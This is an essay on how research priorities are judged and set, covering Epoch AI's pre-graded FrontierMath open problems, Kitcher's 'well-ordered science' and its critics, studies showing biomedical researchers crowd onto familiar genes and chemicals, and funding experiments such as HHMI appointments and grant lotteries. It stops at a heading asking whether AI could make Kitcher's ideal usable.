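In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems for testing AI. The number of problems solved would be a poor measure of how much they mattered, so Epoch asked mathematicians to grade each problem's significance in advance. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them. The table takes its definitions of the four significance tiers from Epoch's *About FrontierMath* and its examples from *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which describes the earlier pilot version.

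| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have tried the problem, which is at least ten years old. It connects to broader questions, but no large research programme gives it priority. | Construct networks that improve a known bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that large networks cannot avoid. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good, but few people outside the subfield would notice. | Construct a family of geometric surfaces with as many singular points as desired, under certain algebraic conditions. |
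| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, called M23. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. | Find a procedure that determines whether a knot will come undone if one strand passes through another once. |

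In the upper tiers, a problem's grade depends on how far outside its own area people would care about the answer. This is close to Weinberg's idea that a field's scientific merit can be judged by how much it helps neighbouring fields. But the board judged how much attention a solution would get, and a result can attract attention without helping anyone's work. This comparison doesn't settle whether the grades reflect anything beyond mathematicians' own interests.

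Epoch AI described its collection of problems as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of those problems. Judging them in advance makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that whatever AI solved can't have been important. When a problem could have gone in either of two tiers, Epoch chose the lower because it did not want to downgrade a problem after somebody had solved it.

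Mathematicians were less confident in their estimates of difficulty. For the pilot, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving each problem. The shortest estimate was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years. Contributors generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

The board also had an easier task than most funders. It did not have to compare mathematics with medicine or divide a budget, and it graded only problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI acknowledges that this restriction excludes very many important questions and tilts the collection towards combinatorics and number theory. A problem that called for a new theory, with no object or algorithm for a program to test, could not be included however important mathematicians thought it was.

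## Does the importance of a scientific question depend on human interests?

Weinberg and Weisskopf disagreed over how much particle physics mattered. One of them may have been wrong, as someone can be wrong about the age of the universe, or they may have wanted different things from science, in which case there was no fact for either to be wrong about. Philosophers usually approach this problem through the puzzle of trivial truths.

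A bucket of a million grains of sand contains about 500 billion pairs of grains, and measuring the distance between each pair would yield 500 billion truths that nobody needs. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) describes a choice between two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Both are true, but any inquirer would open the second door. Most philosophers conclude that science must aim at truths that matter, not just any truths. They disagree about whether a truth matters because of what people want and wonder about, or whether some truths would matter more than others whatever anyone wanted.

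### Maps and the search for a single goal

Kitcher (2001), in *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, writes that inquiry seeks significant truth and that significance is "thoroughly context-dependent". Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, writes that Kitcher's main departure from his earlier views was giving up his belief in a single standard of scientific significance.

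Kitcher's argument starts with maps, as Brown (2010) explains in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*. A subway map is easier to use because it distorts distances and leaves out the hills, while a topographic map shows every hill and is almost useless for changing trains. Kitcher sees "no good reason to believe in the ideal atlas", a set of maps that would serve every purpose. Only the territory contains enough information for that, and it is not a map. He thinks science also has to select, and that what it should select depends on what people want to know.

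Kitcher considers whether science might still have a goal of its own. The usual candidates are finding the laws of nature, unifying all knowledge, and discovering the fundamental causes of things. He asks of each, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?" He sets aside practical and religious answers and finds no convincing answer among the rest.

Kitcher thinks explanation is the most promising candidate for a standard of significance that doesn't depend on human interests. By this standard, a truth is significant if it helps to explain the world. But almost any truth helps to explain something. The distance between two grains of sand might explain why an ant could squeeze between them. Excluding such cases would require a system in which a few basic truths explained everything else, and Kitcher doubts that science has one. In his example, a full chemical account of every conception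 would not help us understand why nearly equal numbers of boys and girls are born. Natural selection does explain it, because when one sex is rarer, parents who have more children of that sex tend to have more grandchildren. Which explanation is useful depends on what somebody has asked.

Another option is to call a truth significant if it leads to further truths. Magnus (2008) replies in *Regarding scientific significance* that a truth is not important just because it helps people catalogue trivia. The further truths have to matter too, so we still need to know what makes them matter. Counting them doesn't help, since most investigations could produce infinitely many.

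### How a question inherits its importance

Kitcher draws significance graphs to show where significance comes from. These are networks of questions, claims and techniques, with arrows from each item to the items that matter because of it. Magnus gives a small example from the study of syphilis before anyone knew that a bacterium caused it.

The question of how to keep people healthy is at the top of the diagram. Because people cared about that, arrows run from it to the questions of what caused syphilis and how to treat it. More arrows run from there to climate and season, because researchers hoped that studying how cases varied with them would give a clue to the cause and perhaps to a treatment. When scientists found the bacterium, the arrows to climate and season disappeared. The facts about climate were still true, but they no longer mattered, because questions about the bacterium had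 taken their place.

Human interests enter this graph only at the top. People could be wrong about whether weather records would help find the cause of syphilis, because that depended on the disease and not on what they wanted.

The question at the top of the syphilis graph has practical significance, because people want to be healthy. Kitcher thinks other questions have epistemic significance, meaning that people want to know the answer for its own sake. Magnus's example is dinosaurs. Fossils may help geologists find minerals, but a child looking at a *Tyrannosaurus* in a museum is curious about the animal itself. Most research has both kinds of significance.

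### How much can rest on curiosity?

Kitcher traces epistemic significance to natural curiosity. Without curiosity, his account would value science only for its uses. Magnus accepts that curiosity can make a question significant, but points out that curiosity is unstable. Students' curiosity about a subject can depend on whether the class is before or after lunch and whether the room has windows.

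Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science is that informed representatives of all human viewpoints would choose research questions together. But they might become curious about different projects if they heard about them in a different order, so there may be no fact about which questions they would choose. Magnus concludes that the ideal can still expose bad priorities, such as neglecting severe, common illnesses to research mild, rare ones, but can't settle how much to spend on space exploration and how much on particle physics.

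Brown objects that Kitcher's appeal to curiosity fails Kitcher's own test. When someone asks why it would be valuable to know how the universe began, Kitcher can only reply that people without natural curiosity won't see the point. Defenders of laws or unification could say the same about their own goals. Curiosity also varies among scientists. Salvador Luria, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, confessed to "a lack of enthusiasm" for the big problems of the universe.

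Brown prefers to start from genuine problems, which arise when something people do stops working. For example, a doctor prescribes the usual antibiotic and the patient doesn't recover. How significant the problem is depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Even a slight doubt about vaccine side effects can matter a great deal, because vaccination is so important. On this account significance is more than a feeling, since the antibiotic fails whether or not anybody is curious about it. But somebody still has to judge how important the activity is, and that judgement seems to depend on human interests.

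### Could some truths matter more in themselves?

People who think significance is objective can challenge Kitcher's test. If we keep asking why something is valuable, we eventually run out of answers, even for health or happiness. Perhaps understanding the world is also valuable in itself, and some truths seem to provide more understanding than others. Newton's law of gravitation covers falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets. Any creature able to follow the law, human or not, would understand more by knowing it than by having only three long lists of measurements.

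The philosopher Theodore Sider holds that the world has a structure of its own and that some concepts match it better than others, or "carve nature at its joints". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything green that is examined before a certain date and anything blue that is not. With enough words like this, people could describe the colour of everything without saying anything false. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, thinks such a description would still be deficient, because its structure would not match the world's. In *Carving at the Joints*, a review of Sider's book, Moore explains that on this view we could collect more and more truths without getting closer to that structure.

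Sider proposes to find nature's joints by choosing concepts and theories together. The best combination predicts the most of what we observe with the simplest, most powerful laws. Mass and charge do much better by this standard than the signs of the zodiac. That result doesn't depend on what anyone wants from physics, although Kitcher could ask why simple, powerful laws are worth having.

Treanor questions whether the two doors hold the same amount of truth, and compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", so someone who prefers to know the first may only want more truth. The sentence about stars also contains many truths, such as that stars form from clouds and that the clouds are hydrogen. So does the sentence about sand, which implies that both grains exist. If the fact about stars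 contains more truth, we could prefer it while caring only about truth.

In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor extends the argument to whole books. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains far more truth than a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a Scottish castle, and it still would if somebody rewrote it as a single sentence. Treanor argues that even breaking sentences down into the simplest possible truths would not give us a reliable count. But he doesn't say what an amount of truth is, so we can't use the idea to compare two research proposals. One could try to measure how closely a person's picture of the world resembles the world, but somebody would have to decide which resemblances count.

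### Hard cases for both views

In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson could not see what would stop Kitcher's ideal deliberators from "giving up on cosmology in favor of cosmetology". Suppose a whole society, well informed about both, stopped caring about the origin of the universe and spent cosmology's funding on beauty treatments. If significance depends entirely on a community's interests, cosmology would no longer be significant for them, and they would have made no mistake. Many people will feel that this society is missing something. Kitcher could consistently reply that this feeling is just our own curiosity, which they don't share, but then we could not say that they are wrong.

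Kitcher could answer the objection that Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas mattered when nobody was interested in them. Mendel's work went unrecognised until years after his death, but scientists at the time were interested in heredity. They failed to see that the peas could help them understand it, so they had missed an arrow in the graph. Magnus points out that this reply requires a change to Kitcher's account, because Kitcher draws the graphs from what researchers know at the time.

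One problem for the objective view is that a truth can involve fundamental concepts and still be unimportant. Distance is a basic concept in physics, yet the exact distance between two particular electrons at noon is as trivial as the distance between two grains of sand. To be important, a truth probably also has to be general, or help to establish a general truth.

Conversely, a truth can be important but far from fundamental. Whether lecanemab gives people with Alzheimer's a few more months of independence matters a great deal to them. But "independence" is not a concept in fundamental physics, and the answer may contain very little truth compared with a law of nature.

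Someone who believes in objective significance can reply that the drug question has practical importance, and that only epistemic importance is independent of human interests. This is the best version of the view, but it leaves much of the research agenda, including most of medicine, dependent on interests. It also doesn't settle how many treatments we should give up for a deeper understanding of the universe. Kitcher describes a stronger form of objectivism, which holds that there is a right way to make that trade-off. He doubts that anyone can work it out, because it is hard to separate what is good for people from what they would prefer on reflection.

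The significance of applied research clearly depends on human interests, but whether the same is true of pure research remains an open question. Kitcher struggles to explain why we should care about anyone's curiosity. His opponents believe that some questions are deeper than others regardless of human interests, but they have trouble measuring that depth.

### Who is best at recognising significance?

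Even if we knew what made a question significant, we would not know who was best at recognising significant questions. Significance could depend entirely on human interests and AI could still be better at recognising it, just as a friend may choose a better birthday present for someone than that person would, although what makes it good depends on that person's tastes. And if significance is objective, AI could still be bad at recognising it. There are therefore four possibilities, since significance may or may not depend on human interests, and in either case AI may or may not be better than people at recognising it.

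Suppose first that significance depends on human interests and that people recognise it better than AI does. Someone caring for a husband with dementia knows which parts of the day are hardest but may never have written this down. An AI trained on published papers would miss it, and so would a scientist who never asked. The best judges of significance may therefore be the people whose lives the research affects, which is a reason to consult them and not just to keep scientists in charge.

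AI might also know better than we do which questions serve our interests. Magnus imagines a woman who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight. A farmer who tells her about it knows of a question that matters to her before she does. An AI could do the same on a larger scale by finding connections that people have missed. It might have noticed that Mendel's peas could explain heredity, even if it had no interest in heredity itself. People might still be entitled to choose the questions, but they could not justify this by saying that they knew best.

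Discovering people's preferences works less well for curiosity. If people's curiosity depends on the order in which they hear about topics, they may have no settled preference for an AI to discover. An AI that recommended questions would then help create the interests it was supposed to serve.

If significance is objective, people could still be better than AI at recognising it, especially if AI learned only from human opinions. A system trained on ratings like the ones research leaders gave SciMuse's ideas could learn to predict very well what such leaders find interesting, but it would tend to have the same blind spots. A system trained on the opinions of botanists in the 1870s would probably have given Mendel's pea experiments a low score. People would have an advantage if laboratory experience taught them things about a problem that ratings leave out.

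Finally, significance could be objective, and AI could recognise it better than people do. AI would be more likely to do so if people trained it on what earlier research had gone on to explain, or rewarded it for finding simple laws that predicted a great deal. Such a system might recommend a question that bored every expert but turned out to be fundamental. For pure research, the competence argument would then favour AI, and the authority argument would lose its premise that significance depends on people's goals. But until somebody had done the research, experts would have trouble telling whether a question that bored them was fundamental. A government would also still have to decide how to divide its budget between fundamental questions and dementia research.

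## How well do human scientists choose their problems?

The competence argument assumes that people are good at choosing research questions. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no list of the best questions to compare with the ones scientists chose. Researchers instead look for patterns that good judgement would not explain, such as scientists in a field returning to the same few subjects while neglecting promising ones. Most of their evidence comes from biomedicine, where databases record which chemicals and genes each paper is about.

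### How closely scientists keep to familiar subjects

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans treated biomedical chemistry as a network in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), the early version of a paper published in 2015. Using 6.46 million abstracts, they linked two chemicals whenever the same paper dealt with both, then classified the links that papers made between 1983 and 2008. Of these, 85.8% repeated a link already in the network, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network.

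These proportions barely changed, even though the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most untried links are presumably pointless, though, and papers that repeat a link don't necessarily repeat an experiment, since two papers on insulin and glucose may ask quite different questions. The data also leave out failed projects that were never published, so scientists may have tried more new links than were counted.

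In a companion paper, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues asked whether this caution is efficient. They analysed over 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, and inferred the rule that scientists seemed to follow, which was to study mostly molecules that were already well connected and their near neighbours. The team then used a supercomputer to try thousands of other rules on a sample of the network, and compared how many experiments each rule needed to uncover it. The scientists' rule worked well in young fields but badly in mature ones. The best rules called for more risk as a field aged, but real scientists took less, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015).

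Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, called the analysis impressive but doubted one of its conclusions. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Fanelli pointed out that an observational study cannot show whether scientists were responding to bad incentives or making sensible scientific decisions.

Genes offer a better test, because there is separate evidence about which ones matter. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of human genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, while 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show certain signs of biological importance, such as a statistical association with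 a disease or other trait, but they received about 13 times as much attention. So scientists favoured important genes, but by much more than the evidence warranted.

Stoeger and colleagues could predict how many papers a gene would have from its physical, chemical and biological features. Most of the predictive power came from 15 features, including the gene's length and how abundant its products are in the body, which affect how easy the gene was to study with older methods. A similar model predicted how much NIH spent on each gene. Adding 3,176 facts about genes' known links to disease raised that prediction's rank correlation with actual spending only from 0.70 to 0.73.

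Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that scientists drop neglected genes when they write up their results. The team examined 148 studies that had measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, the experiments flagged 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts named only 161. No abstract has room for thousands of genes, but the scientists could have included some obscure ones, and they overwhelmingly chose genes that were already well known.

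Alzheimer's research has the same problem. Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of the genes an NIH programme had identified as promising Alzheimer's targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. In 2020, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that even for a new disease, researchers were passing over genes that large experiments had flagged but few people had previously studied.

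Drug companies and other sponsors of clinical trials also stay close to what others have tried. *The clinical trials puzzle* found that 61% of trials tested drugs that regulators had already approved, and that sponsors tended to target the same proteins as earlier trials.

### Do reviewers undervalue new ideas?

Scientists who do try something new may wait years for recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary of the working paper, reports that 11% of articles published in 2001 were novel by this definition. These papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and attracted few citations at first, but were eventually much more likely to be among the most-cited 1%. A committee that judged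 scientists by their citations over two or three years would therefore undervalue some of the most influential work.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how reviewers judged proposals before the research began. They ran a real grant competition at an American medical school, with 150 proposals and 142 reviewers. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly chosen proposals without knowing who had written them. In the main model, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower out of ten than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores. Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, probably because they could see more faults.

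Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but they could not randomize how novel the proposals were. They controlled for many features of the proposals and their authors, but could not rule out that highly novel proposals really were worse bets.

Journals may treat novelty better than funders do. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Journals and funders may differ because a journal's reviewers can see the results of an unusual idea, while a funder's reviewers have to imagine them.

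### Why scientists play safe

Playing safe can be rational for an individual scientist. In Foster and colleagues' data, papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of being published. To maximize expected citations, a scientist should then try a new link only if its chance of publication is above 61%, and a new chemical only if its chance is above 52%. Foster and colleagues could not observe the real chances, but they thought risky projects probably succeed less often than these thresholds require.

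Young scientists have another reason for caution, because one long failure can end a career before later successes make up for it. Taking risks can make more sense for someone who hopes to be famous. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists. But prizes go to people whose gambles succeeded, so this doesn't show how many equally bold scientists failed.

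Peer review adds to the pressure, because NIH panels often want preliminary evidence that a project will work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all the money into that project and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." People remember this story because the gamble worked, and reviewers who gave the same advice to others may often have been right.

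The available tools also affect which genes scientists study. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that might explain which genes scientists highlight. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with the gene. Interest in a gene may also lead to the tools, since laboratories make them for the genes they already study.

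Scientists' caution may rest partly on an outdated belief that papers on obscure genes attract little notice. Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, these papers have typically received more citations than papers on popular genes.

Established scientists can also discourage newcomers, even without meaning to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research areas after an eminent life scientist died early. The 2018 revision of the working paper covers 452 deaths. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field.

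### The case for spreading the bets

A choice that is sensible for each scientist can be bad for science as a whole. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten laboratories want to solve a problem. Method A has a 60% chance of working, and method B, independently, has a 40% chance. If every laboratory chooses the more promising method, all ten use A, and the chance of a solution is 60%. If they split evenly between the methods, they fail only when both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The chance of a solution rises to 76%, even though half the laboratories are knowingly using the worse method.

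This assumes five laboratories can make a method work as well as ten can. If splitting up cut the chances to 40% and 25%, the chance that at least one method works would be only 55%, and everyone should stay on A. The methods also have to be independent. Ten trials of drugs against amyloid are not independent, because they may all fail if amyloid doesn't drive the disease.

Kitcher argued that selfish motives could produce a good division of effort. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. If all ten laboratories use method A, each has a 6% chance of the credit. A laboratory that switched to method B would have a 28% chance, assuming that one laboratory could make B work and that either method is equally likely to finish first if both succeed.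 Others would follow until about six laboratories were using A and four were using B.

The priority rule, which rewards whoever makes a discovery first, should reduce herding, but other rewards work against it. A scientist can build a career on a steady supply of small findings without ever being first to anything important, and can't switch to a less crowded problem if the only available grants are for the popular one. Racing to be first also encourages haste. In a research game run by Tiokhin and Derex (2019), players who faced competition gathered less information before guessing and made more mistakes.

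In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested a related idea in 16 data science competitions. Groups that shared information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. When a good solution spreads quickly, everyone may adopt it and stop looking for a better one.

### The case for caution

Most novel ideas fail, and scientists who leave their own subject often do worse work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It is a strong argument against simply urging scientists to be more adventurous, because a cell biologist who ignores a strange gene may know that someone else should study it.

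John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for work on unreliable research, told Inside Science that gradual progress and pulling existing results together may sometimes be worth more than disruptive innovation. But he also criticized the present system, saying that very little truly innovative research could survive an NIH review panel.

Working on the same problems also lets scientists check one another's results. A field in which everyone studied a different gene would have no duplication, but nobody would notice the mistakes. However, crowding helps only if the teams are independent. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* studied claims about how drugs affect genes, and found that results held up better when separate teams using different methods had produced them. An earlier analysis of 1.5 million published statements about proteins suggested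 that scientists rely too heavily on what others have already claimed, according to The Scientist's *Microparadigms in cell biology?*

### What happens when funders change the rules?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds scientists rather than projects. It appoints them for about five years at a time, reviews them leniently the first time, and lets them change direction whenever they like. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

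Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similar scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH. They estimated that HHMI's support increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which suggests that they were taking more risks and not just doing better work.

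HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to succeed anyway. It also gave them generous budgets. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is probably too large to be true, and Azoulay is unsure whether HHMI's funding model would work beyond a small elite.

Some funders have tried a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but can't reliably rank the good ones. In Boudreau and colleagues' competition, using only the score from the reviewer with the closest expertise, instead of the average of all the reviewers' scores, moved a proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

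New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, 63% supported the lottery and 25% opposed it. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may save less time than its supporters hope. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a lottery trial in 2022 and reported early signs of greater diversity among the winners.

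These results show that a lottery can be workable and acceptable to applicants, but not that it leads to better discoveries. A lottery also can't fund ideas that nobody submits. A better chance of winning one grant for risky work may not be enough to persuade scientists to propose it if they still need a steady supply of papers to keep their jobs.

### Does a poor record justify handing over the choice?

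The evidence weakens the competence argument. In gene research, scientists had good data pointing to neglected genes but still wrote mostly about familiar ones. AI might not choose better, though. A model trained on published papers would learn from a record that over-represents familiar genes, some of which are familiar partly because they were easy to study in the 1980s. If its developers then rewarded it for predicting citations over two years, it would favour the same safe projects.

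Much of the problem also seems to lie in incentives rather than scientists' judgement. Capecchi recognised a good problem, but the funding system made it risky to pursue. Funders can change such incentives while leaving people in charge of the questions. The authority argument only needs human choices to be good enough, and scientists do correct some of their mistakes, as when the share of Alzheimer's drugs targeting amyloid fell. But that correction took years, and the delay harmed patients.

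A field also benefits from having many people choose separately, which a comparison of individual judgement would miss. Suppose an AI improved method A's chance of success from 60% to 70%, and every laboratory then followed its advice to use A. The chance of a solution would be 70%, lower than the 76% the laboratories could have had by splitting up without the AI. An AI that advised a whole field could recommend a split, but only if its users asked how to divide the work and not just which method was best.

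## Should research priorities be decided democratically?

If scientists tend to crowd into familiar subjects, one remedy is to give other people a say in what scientists study. Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science" is one version of this idea. He describes an imaginary procedure for choosing a research agenda and proposes judging real agendas by whether they match its result.

### How the procedure works

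Dale Jamieson's review in Issues in Science and Technology sets out the steps:

1. People representing every human viewpoint learn from scientists what research has found and what it might find next. They also learn from one another what each of them needs.
2. They revise their wishes, then list the problems they want research to address and say how much each one matters.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver what they want.
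4. A disinterested arbitrator uses the list and the estimates to draw up several possible agendas.
5. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

Someone who enters the deliberation wanting a cure for baldness might rank it lower after learning that tuberculosis killed about 1.6 million people in 2002. The deliberators decide how valuable an answer would be, and the experts estimate how likely science is to find it.

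In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) explains that the group has to represent people in every country and people not yet born. It can still fund pure research, because the deliberators might find a theoretical question fascinating enough to fund for its own sake, or learn from history that basic research often proves useful later. Thomas Hunt Morgan, for example, studied fruit flies instead of tackling human heredity directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine.

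Kitcher rejects a plain vote because people who know little about science could overlook promising research or the needs of others. He doesn't want scientists to decide alone either. He traces their claim to independence to the gentlemen of the seventeenth-century Royal Society, whose research was largely a private pursuit. Research now affects everyone, and scientists can easily miss needs they don't share.

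Kitcher's main example is the neglect of diseases that affect the poor. *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher, 2009) defends a "fair-share" principle, which says that if two diseases are equally promising to study, each should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. In 2001 malaria caused the loss of nearly three times as many years of healthy life worldwide as diabetes, but received about a sixth as much research money.

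Kitcher wrote in 2001 that trying to imitate this worldwide discussion would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and at great cost. He asks only that real institutions reliably fund what the ideal group would have chosen. In principle, a dictator who always funded those projects would meet this standard.

### Do the arguments for democracy apply?

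Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that an imaginary vote lacks most of what makes a real one valuable. Nobody takes part in an imaginary vote, so it can't make people better citizens, as some defenders of democracy say real participation does. Others say that voters together tend to find good policies. An ideal group might find even better ones, but we are bad at predicting what it would choose. Keren adds that if we could get the benefits of democracy by imagining votes, we would have a powerful argument against holding real ones.

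Keren thinks equality does not support the ideal either. People have a right to spend their own money and time on the research they like. Astronomers have more at stake than most people in which purely theoretical questions get studied, so a fair system might give them more say. And a democratic society could adopt a principle, such as relieving the most suffering, and follow it without asking what an ideal group would vote for.

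Kitcher could accept much of this. If well-informed representatives would leave pure research to scientists, then under his ideal of well-ordered science it should be left to them. The astronomer's stake also has no bearing on who should choose between research on malaria and research on baldness.

Keren does allow the ideal a smaller role. If we have reason to think the group would reject an agenda, we should check whether somebody has ignored other people's interests. It seems right to me to use the ideal this way, as a warning sign rather than a definition of the right agenda.

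### Can anyone know what the ideal group would choose?

The warning is useful only if we can tell what the group would reject. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that nobody can know what the group would choose. The political philosopher John Rawls also imagined people making a choice, in his case picking principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. He made the task manageable by giving them the same basic wants and a short list of options, yet philosophers still dispute what they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators bring all of humanity's conflicting wishes, and must produce a complete list of projects and decide how much support each gets.

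Even the fair-share principle doesn't follow from Kitcher's description of the group. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, but progress on disease A costs twice as much as the same progress on disease B. A funder with $90 million could favour B, where the money achieves more. It could also spend $45 million on each to make an equal effort, or $60 million on A and $30 million on B to make equal progress. Reasonable deliberators might choose any of these. Comparing medicine with education or cosmology is harder still, because they share no measure like the suffering that diseases cause.

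The fair share principle may also misdirect research. Wang (2025) objects in *On the unfairness of the fair share principle for health research* that estimates of disease burden count only the immediate causes of ill health, not social ones. Chagas disease, for example, spreads through insects that live in the cracks of poor housing. A funder who followed the principle might pay for a Chagas drug and overlook research on housing that could prevent several diseases.

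Kitcher's best reply is that we can recognise a bad agenda without knowing the ideal one. Unless malaria research was much less promising than diabetes research, it is hard to think of a fair principle that would justify the funding gap of 2001. But if the neglect of malaria is obviously unfair, we don't need an imaginary group to tell us so. Larroulet Philippi makes this objection, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's point that we can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like.

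Kitcher has also made a more practical proposal, in which researchers would survey the state of science and the needs of people everywhere, including in countries too poor to fund much research. A representative group would study both surveys and try to balance the available resources. He also favours deliberative polling, in which a representative group of citizens learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, object that in his version experts teach citizens but don't learn from them, which "smacks of indoctrination".

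A real panel can't tell us what the ideal group would choose. But it avoids part of Keren's objection, because real people take part and can defend their own interests.

### What about companies and independent scientists?

Much research is privately funded, so no public panel can set its priorities. Private money paid for about 55% of the world's health research in 2003. Helen Longino asked how such research could fit the ideal. In *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), Kitcher answered that we should resist the trend towards private funding. He thought leaving research to the market was "a disaster" because the market responds to the uninformed wishes of the rich.

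Reiss and Kitcher illustrate the problem with the cost of developing a drug, which they take to average $800 million. They reason that a company will ignore a disease if its sufferers could not together pay that much. Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people in 2002. To cover the cost, each of them would have had to pay over $15,000, roughly twenty years' income for someone living on $2 a day.

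This is a good criticism of commercial research, but it gives a deliberating group no power over companies. Governments have some power, because they can fund research that companies neglect and they grant the patents that make many drugs profitable. A public panel could advise governments on how to use these powers, even if companies remained free to spend their own money as they liked.

An older view is that society benefits most when scientists choose their own research questions. Jamieson traces this view to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the US government, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, and compares it to business executives' claim that unregulated profit-seeking will cure poverty. The best argument for letting scientists choose is that discoveries are unpredictable. Copernicus, for example, was a church lawyer trying to improve the calendar when he arrived at a new astronomy.

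Kitcher replies that families also plan for an uncertain future and revise their plans. That shows planning is possible, but not that it works better than letting scientists choose freely. The gene studies are stronger evidence against the older view, since scientists passed over many promising genes. But those scientists depended on cautious funders, so they were not entirely free. Kitcher's deliberators could also give money to brilliant scientists based on their records alone. The two sides would still disagree over who decides how much money to set aside for such grants.

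### Could AI make the ideal usable?

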